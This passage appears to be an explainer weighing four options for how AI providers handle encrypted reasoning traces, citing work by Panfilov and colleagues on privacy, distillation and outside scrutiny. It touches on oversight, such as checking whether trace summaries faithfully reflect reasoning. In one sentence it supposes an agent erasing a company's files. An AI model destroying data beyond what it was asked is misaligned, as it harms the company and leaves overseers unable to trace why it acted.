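A provider does not have to choose between encrypting every trace and publishing all of them. Four intermediate options help different people:

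| Option | Helps users protect their data | Lets outsiders check the reasoning | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete traces after each turn | Yes | No | The model's earlier reasoning |
| Open the traces of older models | Only for those models | Only for those models | Training material that competitors can still use |
| Give vetted researchers access | Not directly | Yes, for a small group | Full secrecy, and independence if the provider picks the group |
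| Warn users about personal data in traces | Yes | No | Some computing time, and users' patience with false alarms |

Deleting a model's reasoning at the end of each turn leaves nothing for a later attacker to decode. In a stateless interface, the customer's software would still have to carry reasoning blocks during a turn with several tool calls. The provider could encrypt these blocks with a temporary key and destroy the key when the turn ended, which would make any copies useless. However, the model would lose access to its earlier reasoning, and deletion would also destroy evidence. If an agent erased a company's files and the company noticed a week later, even the provider could no longer read the reasoning that led the agent to do it.

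Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers eventually stop encrypting the reasoning traces of models that are no longer among the most capable. Researchers would get many real traces, but only from models that most customers had stopped using. The traces would also remain useful for distillation as long as the older model was better than the student model. The provider would have to open only new traces, because publishing the old encryption key would let anyone read the private data in session logs that users had already shared.

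Vetted access would let specialists study the newest models with less risk of distillation and check, for example, how faithfully the summaries reflect the reasoning. But a provider that chooses its own examiners can leave out its critics, and if researchers are not allowed to publish the traces, the public would have to trust their conclusions. Customers also have not agreed to let strangers read their sessions, so researchers might have to use their own test questions, and models may reason differently in ordinary use.

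At a minimum, Panfilov and colleagues want providers to tell users when personal information has entered hidden reasoning and to explain which cryptographic guarantees protect it. The server could scan each reasoning trace before encrypting it, then report that it contained, say, an address and an API key.

The scan would need to be accurate. In the researchers' study of public logs, the second pass confirmed only about 15 percent of the flagged traces it judged. A warning system using only the first pass would raise roughly six false alarms for every real one, and users would soon ignore it. Warnings left in a published log could also help attackers by showing which blocks were worth decoding. The provider could avoid this by sending the warnings separately to the account's owner. Users would learn which credentials to replace, though not how the model had used their data, and competitors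 would get nothing to train on.
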